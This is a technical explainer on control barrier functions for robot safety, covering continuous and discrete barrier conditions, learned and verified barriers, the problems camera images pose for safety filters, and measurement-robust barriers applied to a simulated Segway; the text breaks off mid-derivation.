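# Control barrier functions for robots that act on camera images

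## What a control barrier function guarantees

Engineers use a control barrier function to keep a robot, car or aircraft inside limits it must not cross, such as a minimum distance from a wall or the edges of a lane. The function assigns a number to every state the machine can be in. The number is positive inside the limits, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. An on-board computer can then calculate how fast any proposed action would lower the number, and substitute another action if the number would fall too fast. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys uses in cruise control, lane keeping, quadrotors, teams of robots and walking machines. The classical theory assumes that the machine's position and speed are known, but a robot that has only a camera must estimate them from images.

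The *state* x is the set of quantities that determine how the system will move next. For a car with an obstacle ahead on a straight road, these are the distance to the obstacle and the speed. The *dynamics* describe how the state changes under an action u, and a *feedback controller* is a rule that picks the action from the present state. The *safe set* contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0, where h is the function just described. A set is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it stays in it. In this theory, "safe" means only that the system stays in the safe set, so a robot that stays still in a safe state counts as safe.

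### From barrier certificates to the barrier condition

Nagumo showed in the 1940s that, for a system with no inputs, the safe set is forward invariant exactly when h does not decrease at any point of the boundary, where h = 0. In the 2000s, researchers verifying hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching, developed much the same idea and called it a *barrier certificate*. A barrier certificate is a function that is at least 0 on every starting state, negative on every unsafe state, and never decreasing along the motion. Finding such a function proves that no permitted starting state leads to an unsafe state, without the need to compute any trajectories.

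A certificate applies to a system whose controller is already fixed. Choosing actions requires a version that leaves the action open. Early versions required that some action keep h from decreasing, which is too strict because a robot ten metres from a wall could never move towards it.

In 2014 Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, loosened the requirement. Their barrier was a function B that grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. They let B rise, but only at a rate of at most γ/B (with γ a positive constant), so that the permitted rise shrinks to nothing near the edge. Infinite values are awkward on an embedded computer, and Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, set beside it a second form in which h goes to zero at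 the edge instead. Most later work uses that one. It applies to *control-affine* systems, in which the action enters linearly:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f is what the system does when the action is zero and g is the effect of the action. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u, and the *barrier condition* is

∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −κ(h(x)),

where κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. The right-hand side is a speed limit on the loss of safety margin. With plenty of margin h may drop quickly; at h = 0 it may not drop at all. The function h is a control barrier function (a *barrier*, for short) if at every safe state at least one available action satisfies the inequality.

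If h is a barrier, the safe set is forward invariant under any Lipschitz continuous feedback controller (roughly, one whose action never jumps as the state varies) that always satisfies the barrier condition. To prove this, note that h = 0 on the boundary, so κ(h) = 0 and the barrier condition keeps h from decreasing there. Forward invariance then follows from Nagumo's theorem.

The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues also requires that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary, a condition the earlier statement left out. To see why this matters, suppose a point moves along a line at speed 1 towards a limit at x = 1 and cannot stop. Take h = (1 − x)³. Then h falls at the rate 3(1 − x)², which equals κ(h) if κ(h) = 3h^(2/3). The inequality holds at every safe state, but the point still passes through the limit because the gradient of h is zero there.

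If the inequality also holds in a region outside the safe set, where h and κ(h) are negative, it forces h to rise. A robot that noise or a modelling error has pushed over the limit therefore moves back towards the safe set. The condition is also not very restrictive. If a closed and bounded safe set meets the same slope requirement and some controller can keep the system inside it, then h satisfies the barrier condition on that set for some κ.

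### The nearest safe action

For a given state the barrier condition is linear in u, so the actions that satisfy it fill a half-space, everything on one side of a plane. A *safety filter* exploits this. It takes the action proposed by a *nominal policy*, a controller or person whose proposals need not be safe. It lets the action through if it lies in the half-space and otherwise replaces it with the nearest action that does:

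minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² over u, subject to the barrier condition.

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and computers solve small ones very fast. Ames and colleagues cite quadratic programs for stabilising machines that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars. With a single barrier and no limits on the action, a formula gives the answer directly.

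*Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) gives a simple example. An object moves along a line with a wall at 1 m and must stay at 3 m or beyond. Its nominal policy steers it towards 0 m, on the far side of the wall, with velocity −0.5x, where x is its position. The action is the object's velocity, h = x − 3, and κ(h) = 3h, so the quadratic program picks the larger of −0.5x and −3(x − 3). In simulation, an object that starts at 5, 7 or 10 m follows the nominal policy until it reaches 3.6 m, where the two velocities are equal. The filter then sets the velocity to −3(x − 3), and the object slows as it approaches 3 m. An object that starts at 2 m, already past the limit, moves back towards 3 m.

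### Discrete time

A robot's computer acts in steps. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, carried the idea over to discrete time, with a two-legged robot navigating among moving obstacles as their application. In its commonest form the discrete barrier condition is

h(next state) ≥ α · h(present state), with 0 ≤ α < 1.

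α is the fraction of the current margin h that each step must preserve. Safety follows by induction. If h is at least 0 before a step, then αh is at least 0, so h is at least 0 after the step, and the same argument applies to every later step. After k steps, at least αᵏ of the original margin remains. The proof uses neither derivatives nor continuity.

For example, a robot is driving toward a wall at its top speed of 1 m/s and can change speed instantly. Each step lasts 0.1 s, the required clearance is 0.1 m, h is its distance from the wall in metres minus 0.1, and α = 0.5. A step at speed u shortens the distance by 0.1u, so the condition becomes u ≤ 5h.

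| Distance (m) | h (m) | Speed limit from the condition (m/s) | Distance after the step (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 (the robot does 1.0) | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 (the robot does 1.0) | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The filter doesn't change the robot's speed until the robot is 0.3 m from the wall. After that, the margin halves at every step, and the distance approaches 0.1 m without reaching it. A larger α makes the robot slow down earlier. At α = 0.9 the condition becomes u ≤ h, and the robot has to start slowing down 1.1 m from the wall. At α = 0 the robot can stay at full speed until it is 0.2 m from the wall and use up the whole margin in its last step.

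The optimisation is harder in discrete time. Agrawal and Sreenath found that the filter becomes a nonlinear program, though under certain conditions they could write it as a quadratic program with quadratic constraints. This is because the condition now contains h at the next state instead of the slope of h at the current one, so any curvature in h carries over into the constraint on u. *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2025) states that for control-affine dynamics the constraint is convex only if h is concave.

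In the wall example h is linear, which keeps the problem convex. With a round pillar, the permitted next positions are everything outside a disc, and a point between two of them may lie inside the pillar. The problem is then no longer convex, so solvers take longer and may miss the best answer. Usevitch and colleagues avoid this by treating the obstacle as a flat wall, which they recompute at every step. They find the obstacle's nearest point to the current state, place a plane there, and keep the next state on the robot's side of it. This requires solving two convex programs in sequence and rules out some safe moves. They tested the method in simulation on a bicopter, an aircraft with two rotors.

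Then there is the time between steps. *Self triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) points out that the continuous theory is at odds with digital controllers, which can change the action only at discrete times. Suppose the wall robot uses the continuous condition with κ(h) = 15h but updates its speed every 0.1 s. At h = 0.05 m the condition permits 0.75 m/s. Held for a tenth of a second, that speed carries the robot 0.075 m, which is 2.5 cm past the limit. (With κ(h) = 5h the same robot would reproduce the table.)

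The discrete condition avoids this failure but allows another, because it constrains the state only at the sampling instants. Suppose a very small robot is 5 cm short of the centre of a post 4 cm thick, and one step at full speed takes it through the post to 5 cm beyond the centre. The robot is 3 cm from the post's surface both before and after the step, so the condition holds for any α despite the collision.

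### Candidates and valid barriers

A function that is positive where the robot is safe is simple to write down, but it is only a *candidate* control barrier function until someone shows that every safe state has an action satisfying the barrier condition. The difference is easy to miss because the candidate looks reasonable.

Suppose the wall robot now has mass and brakes, so its action is acceleration, and its braking is limited to a. At speed v it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 2 m at 2 m/s with braking of 1 m/s². Let h be the distance to the wall. When the robot is 1.5 m away and moving at 2 m/s, h is well above zero, but the robot will hit the wall at 1 m/s even with the brakes fully on. The barrier condition gives no useful warning either, because the rate of change of h is −v, which does not depend on the action.

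The repair is to subtract the stopping distance:

h = distance − v²/(2a).

Under full braking this h stays constant, so some action always satisfies the condition, and h is valid. Ames and colleagues use this construction for lane keeping, where a car may stray at most 0.9 m from the centre of its lane and its sideways acceleration is limited. Their cruise-control example shows what happens without it. A car set to travel at 22 m/s comes up behind one doing 10 m/s and has to keep a gap of 1.8 seconds. In simulation the first barrier, distance minus 1.8 times speed, kept the gap, but it also required acceleration and braking outside the usual comfort limits, because it didn't bound the force at the wheels. Ames and colleagues then built barriers that account for the braking limit.

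A popular alternative keeps the plain distance and also constrains its rate of change. For the wall, this means v ≤ γ₁h, a speed limit proportional to the margin, which the filter enforces through the acceleration. Moon and colleagues work this out with γ₁ = 4.5 per second and assume unlimited acceleration. That assumption matters because a robot moving at exactly the speed limit has to brake at γ₁v to stay within it. At 2 m/s that is 9 m/s², nine times what the robot above can do. In 2016 Ames and colleagues called the design of such barriers under input limits an open question.

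One general way to construct a barrier function h that respects the limits is to pick an emergency manoeuvre and define h as the smallest distance that would occur if the robot began the manoeuvre from its present state. The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues gives conditions under which this h is a valid barrier, with the manoeuvre always supplying an action that satisfies the barrier condition. For full braking in front of a wall, h is the distance to the wall minus v²/(2a). For a complicated robot there is no known formula, so the computer must simulate the manoeuvre and estimate the gradient of h numerically, which takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the largest safe set numerically from the dynamics, has the same problem.

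### Lipschitz constants and learned barriers

What a barrier guarantees in practice depends largely on its Lipschitz constant. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than L times that amount. The distance to a wall has L = 1, because moving a centimetre changes the distance by at most a centimetre. The stopping-distance barrier is steeper. Its slope with respect to speed has magnitude v/a, so at 2 m/s with 1 m/s² of braking, an error of 0.1 m/s in the speed changes h by about 0.2 m.

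The Lipschitz constant L limits how much h can change over a given distance, so the value of h at one point bounds its values nearby. For the distance to the post, L = 1. During a straight 10 cm step, the robot is never more than 5 cm from the nearer end of the step, so h is at most 5 cm lower than its value at that end. If the filter requires h ≥ 5 cm at every sampling instant, h cannot fall below zero in between, which rules out the step through the post.

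The same reasoning can be used to check a learned barrier. Researchers learn barriers because it is hard to write one by hand for anything more complicated than the examples above. They usually represent h as a neural network, sample many states, and train the network with a penalty wherever the barrier condition fails. A learned h still needs to be verified, because a low penalty at the samples doesn't show that the condition holds at other states, and a single violation between two samples can be enough to let the robot leave the safe set.

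When the state is known, there are several ways to check that the condition holds everywhere. For polynomial dynamics and a polynomial h, *sum-of-squares programming* tries to write certain expressions as sums of squares, which would prove that they are never negative. Another approach pairs the learner with a solver that searches for states where the condition fails and returns each one it finds for further training. A third samples the state space densely enough that the Lipschitz constants of h and of the dynamics guarantee the condition between samples too.

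Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, build the check into the learning. Their data are single steps, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed. They cover the state space with triangles whose corners are sampled states, let the computer choose a value of h at every corner, and make h linear across each triangle. The result is *piecewise affine*, meaning flat pieces joined at the edges, and a neural network with the common ReLU units (which pass on positive inputs and output zero for the rest) computes functions of the same kind. The paper counts negative values as safe; with the sign turned round, the requirement at each corner is

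h(next state) > α · h(corner) + b · L · c.

Here c is the largest distance between corners of the triangle, measured over states and actions together, L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and b bounds the slope of h. Two state-action pairs that differ by at most c lead to next states that differ by at most Lc, and the values of h at those next states differ by at most bLc. If the corners meet the condition with a margin of at least bLc, every state between them meets it too. The optimisation sets a separate α for each triangle along with the corner values. It is not convex, so it is solved through a series of convex problems, which may give a smaller safe set than the best one.

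This guarantee is deterministic and needs no model of the dynamics, but it does need a true upper bound on L. Strong and colleagues note that L can be estimated from data, but an estimate that is too low would invalidate the proof without anyone noticing. They demonstrated the method on systems with two state variables. Larger systems are harder because the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 sample points along each axis, there are 10,000 corners in two dimensions and a trillion in six.

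### What the guarantee presupposes

The theorem holds only if h is valid, the robot can carry out the required action, and the dynamics and state are correct. The first two conditions tend to fail together. Zeng's *Challenges of Control Barrier Functions* describes how the barrier condition and the limits on the action can contradict each other, leaving the filter's optimisation with no solution. The same conflict can arise in discrete time. Engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the optimisation violate the barrier condition but penalises it heavily for doing so. The filter then always returns an action, but the theorem doesn't cover that action when the slack is nonzero.

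Even with a valid h and no limits on the action, the continuous theory has a smaller gap, because it requires the filter's output to vary without jumps. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the quadratic program meets this requirement. In the same year, Ames and colleagues said they could not yet guarantee this for the program with added limits on the action.

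Errors in the dynamics are easier to tolerate, up to a point. Xu and colleagues also extend the theory to cover perturbations of the dynamics. Some of the tolerance comes from the filter's limit on each step. Suppose the wall robot's wheels slip or its motor is miscalibrated, and it travels further in each step than the filter predicts. With α = 0.5, the filter never lets the predicted motion use more than half the remaining margin in one step, so the robot can go up to twice as far as predicted and still keep its clearance.

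The guarantee has no such cushion for errors in the state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, note that a controller needs the exact state to enforce the barrier condition. If the wall robot's sensor overestimates the distance by 5 cm, the filter still correctly halves the measured margin at every step, but the robot comes to rest 5 cm from the wall instead of 10. A more cautious α slows the approach but does not change where the robot stops. A camera adds a further difficulty because, unlike the wall robot's sensor, it does not output a distance.

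## Why the barrier condition is hard to check from an image

Suppose the wall robot has a camera in place of its distance sensor. Let f(x, u) be the state one step after the robot takes action u in state x. The *observation map* o turns a state and its surroundings into an image, so the robot now sees o(x), and after the step it will see o(f(x, u)). If the barrier h takes an image as its input, the discrete barrier condition becomes

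h(o(f(x, u))) ≥ α · h(o(x)).

*Enforcing safety for vision-based controllers* (Tong, Dawson and Fan, 2022) uses this condition with the opposite sign. The right side can be computed from the latest camera image alone, but the left side requires an image from a place the robot hasn't reached yet, and a different one for each action the filter considers.

Tong and colleagues use images with four numbers per pixel, three for colour and one for depth, so a 640 by 480 image contains 1,228,800 numbers. A robot driving on a flat floor has a state of about four numbers: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. Engineers can write down f for those four, but they have no comparable formula for the image.

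The image's size is only part of the difficulty, because h reduces the image to a single number. For a robot that can change its speed instantly, Tong and colleagues define h as the smallest depth in the image minus the required clearance. Only one of the image's 1,228,800 numbers determines h, but the filter can't predict which pixel will hold the smallest depth after the step, or how small that depth will be.

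### From action to pixels

When a robot takes a step, different parts of its camera image move by different amounts. In a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels, a point appears 500 × (sideways offset ÷ distance ahead) pixels from the centre. A point 0.5 m to the side and 2 m ahead appears 125 pixels out, and so does a point 1 m to the side and 4 m ahead. If the camera moves 10 cm forward, the nearer point shifts to 132 pixels and the farther one to 128. A colour image alone therefore doesn't determine how its pixels will move. With depth, the robot can calculate where the visible points will go, but the step also uncovers surfaces that the earlier image didn't show.

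The barrier condition is easier to check with lidar, which measures distances along laser beams. Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates*, predict the next scan by shifting and rotating the points in the current one. They say their method doesn't extend easily to cameras because a model of how images change is much harder to build.

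In continuous time, the missing model shows up as a missing derivative. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025), in *ORN-CBF*, start from a barrier h(x, o) that depends on both the state and the latest observation, here also written o. Its rate of change has two parts, and the barrier condition is

∇ₓh · ẋ + ∇ₒh · ȯ ≥ −κ(h).

The dynamics give ẋ, but ȯ, the rate at which the observation changes, is unknown. A model of the sensor can provide part of ȯ, but not the part due to obstacles the sensor hasn't detected yet.

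For images, ȯ may not exist. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (Nagaraj, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk, 2011) uses the example of a black disk on a white background. If a disk of radius R moves a short distance δ, the old and new images differ in two thin crescents with a total area of about 4Rδ. Every point in the crescents flips between black and white, so the sum of the squared differences is proportional to δ. The distance between the images is the square root of that sum, so it is proportional to √δ, and a movement 100 times smaller still changes the image a tenth as much. The ratio of image change to movement therefore grows without limit as the movement shrinks, so the image has no derivative with respect to the disk's position, and the observation map has no Lipschitz constant.

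A real camera averages the light over each pixel, which softens the jump in brightness but leaves a very steep change at every sharp edge. Blurring the image softens this change further but removes detail.

The discrete condition contains no derivatives, so it is still defined when the image changes abruptly, but the prediction has to include that change. If the robot turns left and a chair 0.4 m away enters the frame, the smallest depth might fall from 2 m to 0.4 m in one step, with nothing in the previous image to show that the chair was there.

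### Different states, same image

Nagaraj and colleagues note that a sphere of uniform colour looks the same however it is turned, so its orientation cannot be determined from an image. This kind of ambiguity can be more dangerous for robots. A street with a child behind a parked van can produce exactly the same image as a street with no child, and any barrier function that takes only the image as input gives both the same value. Tong and colleagues limit their definition of safety to what the cameras can see, so it excludes collisions in blind spots. They suggest adding cameras to cover the blind spots, which would increase the computation at every step.

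A single frame also doesn't show speed. If the wall robot is 1.5 m from the wall and can brake at 1 m/s², it can stop in time from 1 m/s but not from 2 m/s. If the shutter is fast enough to avoid blur, photographs taken from that position at the two speeds are identical, so a barrier function whose only input is the photograph misclassifies one of the two states.

The usual remedy is to give the filter more than a single image. For robots that control their acceleration, Tong and colleagues subtract β times the estimated speed from h and tune β by experiment. They used β = 1. For the robot above, this subtracts at least the stopping distance at speeds up to 2 m/s, but too little at higher speeds. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, give their filter three successive frames and the speed from the wheels. Compression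 can undo such remedies. An encoder, a network that reduces an image to a short vector, may produce the same vector for states that could be distinguished from the images.

### Defining and checking a safe set of images

When the state is known, the safe set is usually given by a formula, such as "distance at least 10 cm". Depth images also allow a formula because each pixel holds a distance, but colour images don't. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of the set of all images with a car 5 metres ahead. This set has no clear mathematical description, because the images vary with the look of the car, the weather and everything else on the road.

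Some hazards are hard to express as distances. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot arm has to lift an open bag without spilling its contents, and the filter has only colour images from a wrist camera and an external camera. Distance can be too crude a measure even where it applies. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CRA* that geometry-based filters account for where an obstacle is but not what it is, although a person carrying something hot may need more room than a chair in the same place.

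Even with a safe set defined, a designer still has to show that every safe state has an action that satisfies the condition. Checking every possible image is infeasible. Even a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels with only two brightness levels has 2¹²⁸ possible versions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Almost none of them look like something a camera would see, but *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that there is no established method for describing mathematically which images a real system might encounter.

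Researchers can instead sample states and simulate the observation at each one. Dawson and colleagues did this at 100,000 states for their lidar barrier and found a permissible action every time, but they acknowledge that this is not a proof. For a camera, the sample would also have to cover lighting, textures and weather, none of which is part of the robot's state.

### Does the filter need the next image?

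Tong and colleagues say that control barrier functions have been poorly suited to cameras because the safety filter must predict future observations. Whether the filter needs to predict them depends on what the barrier function h takes as its input.

Suppose that a function q recovers the state from any image, so that q(o(x)) = x. Dean and colleagues make this assumption. The filter can then calculate x from the present image, use the dynamics to find f(x, u), and check a barrier on the state in the ordinary way. Rewriting that barrier as a function of images doesn't bring the next image back. If H(image) = h(q(image)), then

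H(o(f(x, u))) = h(q(o(f(x, u)))) = h(f(x, u)),

and the observation map cancels. In practice q is a learned estimate with some error, for which the measurement-robust barriers of Dean and colleagues add a margin.

The cancellation works only if different states always give different images, so it fails when a van hides a child or when a photograph doesn't show the robot's speed. Dawson and colleagues note that this assumption suits a camera that views the whole scene from outside, but doesn't readily apply to one mounted on the robot.

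Without such a q, a barrier on images requires some kind of prediction. The filter needs only the next value of h, however, and a network can learn to estimate an action's safety directly from the current image. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) compares two ways of judging an action: predicting the future state with a learned world model, and scoring the action directly with a Q function from reinforcement learning. The world model probably does better when the vision network is well suited to learning one, and otherwise the Q function is preferable. A Q function's score still depends on what will happen next, but the function doesn't output a predicted observation that engineers could compare with the real one.

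Yoo and colleagues also don't need the next image. In a simulator that supplies the exact positions of the robot and a moving person, an ordinary barrier filter corrects proposed actions. A network then learns to reproduce the corrections from three camera frames, the robot's speed and the proposed action. The simulated filter ignores anyone who was out of view in all three frames, because the network couldn't learn to react to a person it couldn't see. The trained network is fast and needs no map, but the theorem covers the filter in the simulator, not the network.

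Derajić and colleagues avoid prediction by holding the observation fixed between updates. The observation is a grid map showing which patches of floor are occupied, and each new map produces a new barrier. Only the state varies until the next map arrives, so the ȯ term disappears. They have to assume that nothing in the next map will immediately make the robot unsafe. At 1 m/s with five maps a second, a stationary obstacle can be up to 20 cm inside the edge of the map when it first appears, and the robot must still be able to avoid it. They exclude obstacles that suddenly emerge from behind something nearby, which a robot in a building may meet at any doorway.

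### Barriers on positions and on observations

Researchers accept these difficulties because a barrier defined on the robot's position becomes wrong when an obstacle moves. Suppose h is the robot's distance from the spot where a floor plan shows a chair, minus half a metre. If someone moves the chair two metres, the filter keeps the robot away from the chair's old position and lets it drive into the chair. A barrier defined on the smallest measured depth accounts for the chair's new position, provided the chair is in view.

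Dawson and colleagues note that the theorem's guarantee also holds for a valid barrier h on observations, because the composition h(o(x)) is a barrier on states. They trained one barrier on lidar scans in a fixed scene with eight randomly placed obstacles, and another in the same way on the robot's state. They then simulated a car-like robot in 500 random scenes. With the lidar barrier, the robot never collided and reached its goal within 10 seconds in 93.2% of runs. With the state barrier, it sometimes collided and reached its goal in time less often. On a real robot, the lidar barrier also worked when someone threw an obstacle into the robot's path.

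The comparison is a little unfair to barriers on the state, because the one that Dawson and colleagues trained had no information about where the new obstacles were. The comparison shows that a memorised floor plan doesn't transfer to a new scene. A planner that computed the free space around the robot from current measurements was safe in 99.6% of the same runs, so up-to-date information about obstacles probably matters more than whether h takes scans or positions as input. However, the planner took 102 milliseconds per decision, compared with 18 for the lidar barrier.

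### Offline verification with generated images

A different approach is to prove, before the robot moves, that a fixed controller is safe. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for a small aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 m/s using a camera on its wing. The state consists of the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The controller uses a network to estimate both from an 8 by 16 greyscale image, and a simple rule to turn the estimates into a steering angle.

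Katz and colleagues replaced the unknown observation map with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images resembling its training data. The generator takes the two state variables and two further numbers that account for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128. Katz and colleagues divided the state space into 16,384 cells and used a verification tool to bound the steering angles possible in each cell, whatever the two extra numbers were. From these bounds and the dynamics, they computed every cell that the aircraft could reach next. Repeating this step gives the *reachable set*, which contains every state the aircraft could get to and possibly some that it couldn't.

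The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position with a reasonably small heading error. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for states near the runway's edge with the nose pointing outwards.

All of this holds only for images that the generator can produce, and it was trained on images from 200 metres of one runway in a flight simulator. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. They found that one version of the generator, which they rejected, seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line. The measure doesn't cover conditions missing from the training images, and they leave other weather and times of day to future work.

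Scaling up is also difficult. Cai and colleagues found that the method of Katz and colleagues overestimates the reachable set. They reduced the excess by analysing several steps of the control loop together as one large network. On the taxiing problem, the final set from Katz and colleagues' method was 175% larger than theirs. On an emergency-braking problem with 24 times as many image values, the older method couldn't prove any state safe, while theirs gave usable results. They add that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

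A safety filter requires less checking than the runway proof by Katz and colleagues, because it covers only the actions available now and not every state the robot might reach. It also works with any nominal policy, whereas the proof no longer applies once someone retrains the controller. But Katz and colleagues could train their generator on a place they knew in advance, while a filter may have to predict views of a building that the robot is seeing for the first time.

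### Four routes

Engineers have tried four main ways to get a usable barrier condition from camera images or similar measurements. If the image determines the state, they can estimate the state, bound the error and make the filter allow for the worst case. With lidar or a depth camera, they can shift the measured points to where the robot's motion would put them and apply the barrier to the shifted points. A robot that builds a 3D model of the scene as it drives can render the image it would see after each candidate action. Tong and colleagues do this with a neural radiance field to obtain the left side of the condition. Engineers can also compress the image into a latent vector and learn how actions change it, so that the filter predicts a short vector instead of a million pixel values.

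## A Segway balanced from camera images

A Segway is a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over unless its motors keep correcting its lean. Dean and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated Segway with a camera pointed at it. Their approach, which stays closest to the classical theory, estimates the state from the image and then applies a barrier to the estimate. Because the estimate always contains some error, they tighten the barrier condition until it holds at every state the robot could actually be in, given that error. If some action always satisfies the tightened condition, h is a *measurement-robust control barrier function*.

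### The tightened condition

Let x̂ be the state that a learned function estimates from the image, and let ε be an upper bound on the distance between x̂ and the true state x. The bound may vary from image to image, but the experiments use a constant.

The filter checks the barrier condition only at x̂ and subtracts a margin to cover how much closer the true state could be to violating it. Ideally, it would find an action that satisfies the condition at every state within ε of x̂, but Dean and colleagues note that this is hard to verify for an arbitrary barrier and may not fit into a convex program.

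To write this down, let F(x) = ∇h(x)·f(x) be the rate at which h changes when the action is zero, and let G(x) = ∇h(x)·g(x) be the effect of the action on that rate. The ordinary barrier condition is then F(x) + G(x)u ≥ −κ(h(x)), and the measurement-robust condition is

F(x̂) + G(x̂)u − ε(L_F + L_κ) − εL_G‖u‖ ≥ −κ(h(x̂)).

Here L_F and L_G are the Lipschitz constants of F and G, L_κ is the Lipschitz constant of κ(h(x)) as a function of the state, and ‖u‖ is the size of the action.

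The penalty ε(L_F + L_κ) is the same for every action. It allows for h falling faster at the true state than at the estimate, and for the true margin being smaller than the estimated one, in which case κ permits only a slower fall.

The penalty εL_G‖u‖ grows with the action because the filter calculates the action's effect at a slightly wrong state, and a larger action magnifies the error. For example, a robot driving towards a wall at speed u closes the distance at the rate u cos θ, where θ is the angle between its heading and the shortest line to the wall. An error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in θ changes that rate by up to 0.1 m/s at a speed of 1 m/s, and by up to 0.2 m/s at 2 m/s.

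The proof of safety is short. Define c(x, u) = F(x) + G(x)u + κ(h(x)), so that the ordinary barrier condition is c(x, u) ≥ 0. If x is within ε of x̂, then F differs between the two states by at most εL_F, κ(h) by at most εL_κ, and G·u by at most εL_G‖u‖. Therefore

c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − ε(L_F + L_κ + L_G‖u‖).

The measurement-robust condition makes the right-hand side at least zero, so the action satisfies the ordinary condition at the true state, even though that state is unknown. Forward invariance then follows from the usual theorem.

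For the wall robot in continuous time, h falls at exactly the robot's speed, wherever the robot is. F is therefore 0 and G is −1 at every state, L_F and L_G are both zero, and only the fixed penalty remains. With κ(h) = 5h, L_κ is 5 and the condition becomes

u ≤ 5(estimated distance − 0.1 − ε).

At an estimated distance of 30 cm, the ordinary filter permits 1.0 m/s. Setting ε = 5 cm lowers the limit to 0.75 m/s and makes the robot stop at an estimated distance of 15 cm. If the sensor overestimates by 5 cm, the robot is really 10 cm from the wall, which is the required clearance, but if it underestimates by 5 cm, the robot stops 20 cm away, 10 cm farther than required.

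### From a quadratic program to a cone program

The ordinary barrier condition confines the action to one side of a plane. The term ‖u‖ bends that plane. When the action is a single number, ‖u‖ is just |u|, and two linear inequalities can replace the bent one. With two or more numbers the boundary is curved, and the condition has the form

εL_G‖u‖ ≤ G(x̂)u + s,

where s collects everything that does not depend on the action. The points (u, t) with ‖u‖ ≤ t form a cone, which mathematicians call a second-order cone, and the permitted actions are a slice through it. For an action with two components, the slice is the inside of an ellipse, a parabola or one branch of a hyperbola.

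All these regions are convex, so the filter can still reliably find the nearest permitted action. Replacing the quadratic objective with an extra variable adds a second cone constraint and turns the problem into a *second-order cone program*. Standard solvers handle these quickly, but the simple formula for the quadratic program with one barrier no longer applies.

The safety theorem requires a controller whose output doesn't jump. The existing proof that the quadratic program meets this requirement relies on smooth constraints, and the cone isn't smooth at its point. Dean and colleagues prove that the cone program meets the requirement if it has a slack variable and every measurement has some possible error. They leave the version without slack, which always enforces the safety condition, to future work.

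### How much error a barrier can tolerate

A large ε may leave no action that satisfies the measurement-robust condition. There are two ways to satisfy it. If the action's effect outweighs its penalty, meaning ‖G(x̂)‖ > εL_G, then a large enough action in the right direction will do. Otherwise every action makes matters worse, and the condition can hold only if it holds with the action at zero. From this, Dean and colleagues derive a tolerable error at each state:

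ε̄(x) = ½ · max{ ‖G(x)‖ / L_G , (F(x) + κ(h(x))) / (L_F + L_κ) }.

If the error stays below ε̄(x) throughout the safe set, h is a valid measurement-robust barrier. The factor of a half is needed because a designer has to check the true states in advance, without knowing which estimates the camera will produce. At an estimate ε away from x, G may already be smaller by εL_G, and the condition requires a further margin of εL_G.

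For the wall robot L_G is zero, so the tolerable error is infinite. However bad the estimate, the robot can satisfy the condition by reversing fast enough, but only because there is nothing behind it. If a very small robot in a corridor 40 cm wide must stay 10 cm from both walls, its two margins add up to 20 cm. Each wall's condition limits the speed towards that wall to 5 × (margin − ε), and a negative limit forces the robot away. If ε exceeds 10 cm, the robot can't satisfy both conditions. Midway between the walls, for example, each condition would force it towards the other wall.

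A Segway is in the same position, because it can fall forwards or backwards. Dean and colleagues use one barrier for each direction:

h₁ = −θ̇ + λ(c − θ) and h₂ = θ̇ + λ(c + θ).

Here θ is the pitch measured from the angle at which the Segway balances, θ̇ is the pitch rate, c is the largest permitted lean, and λ is a positive constant. The first barrier limits the speed at which the Segway may tip forwards to at most λ times the angle left before it reaches c, and the second does the same for tipping backwards. The barriers must include the pitch rate because the motors cannot change the pitch directly.

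Any torque that raises h₁ lowers h₂ by the same amount. If κ(h) = kh for some constant k, adding the two measurement-robust conditions cancels the torque's effect and leaves only the penalties:

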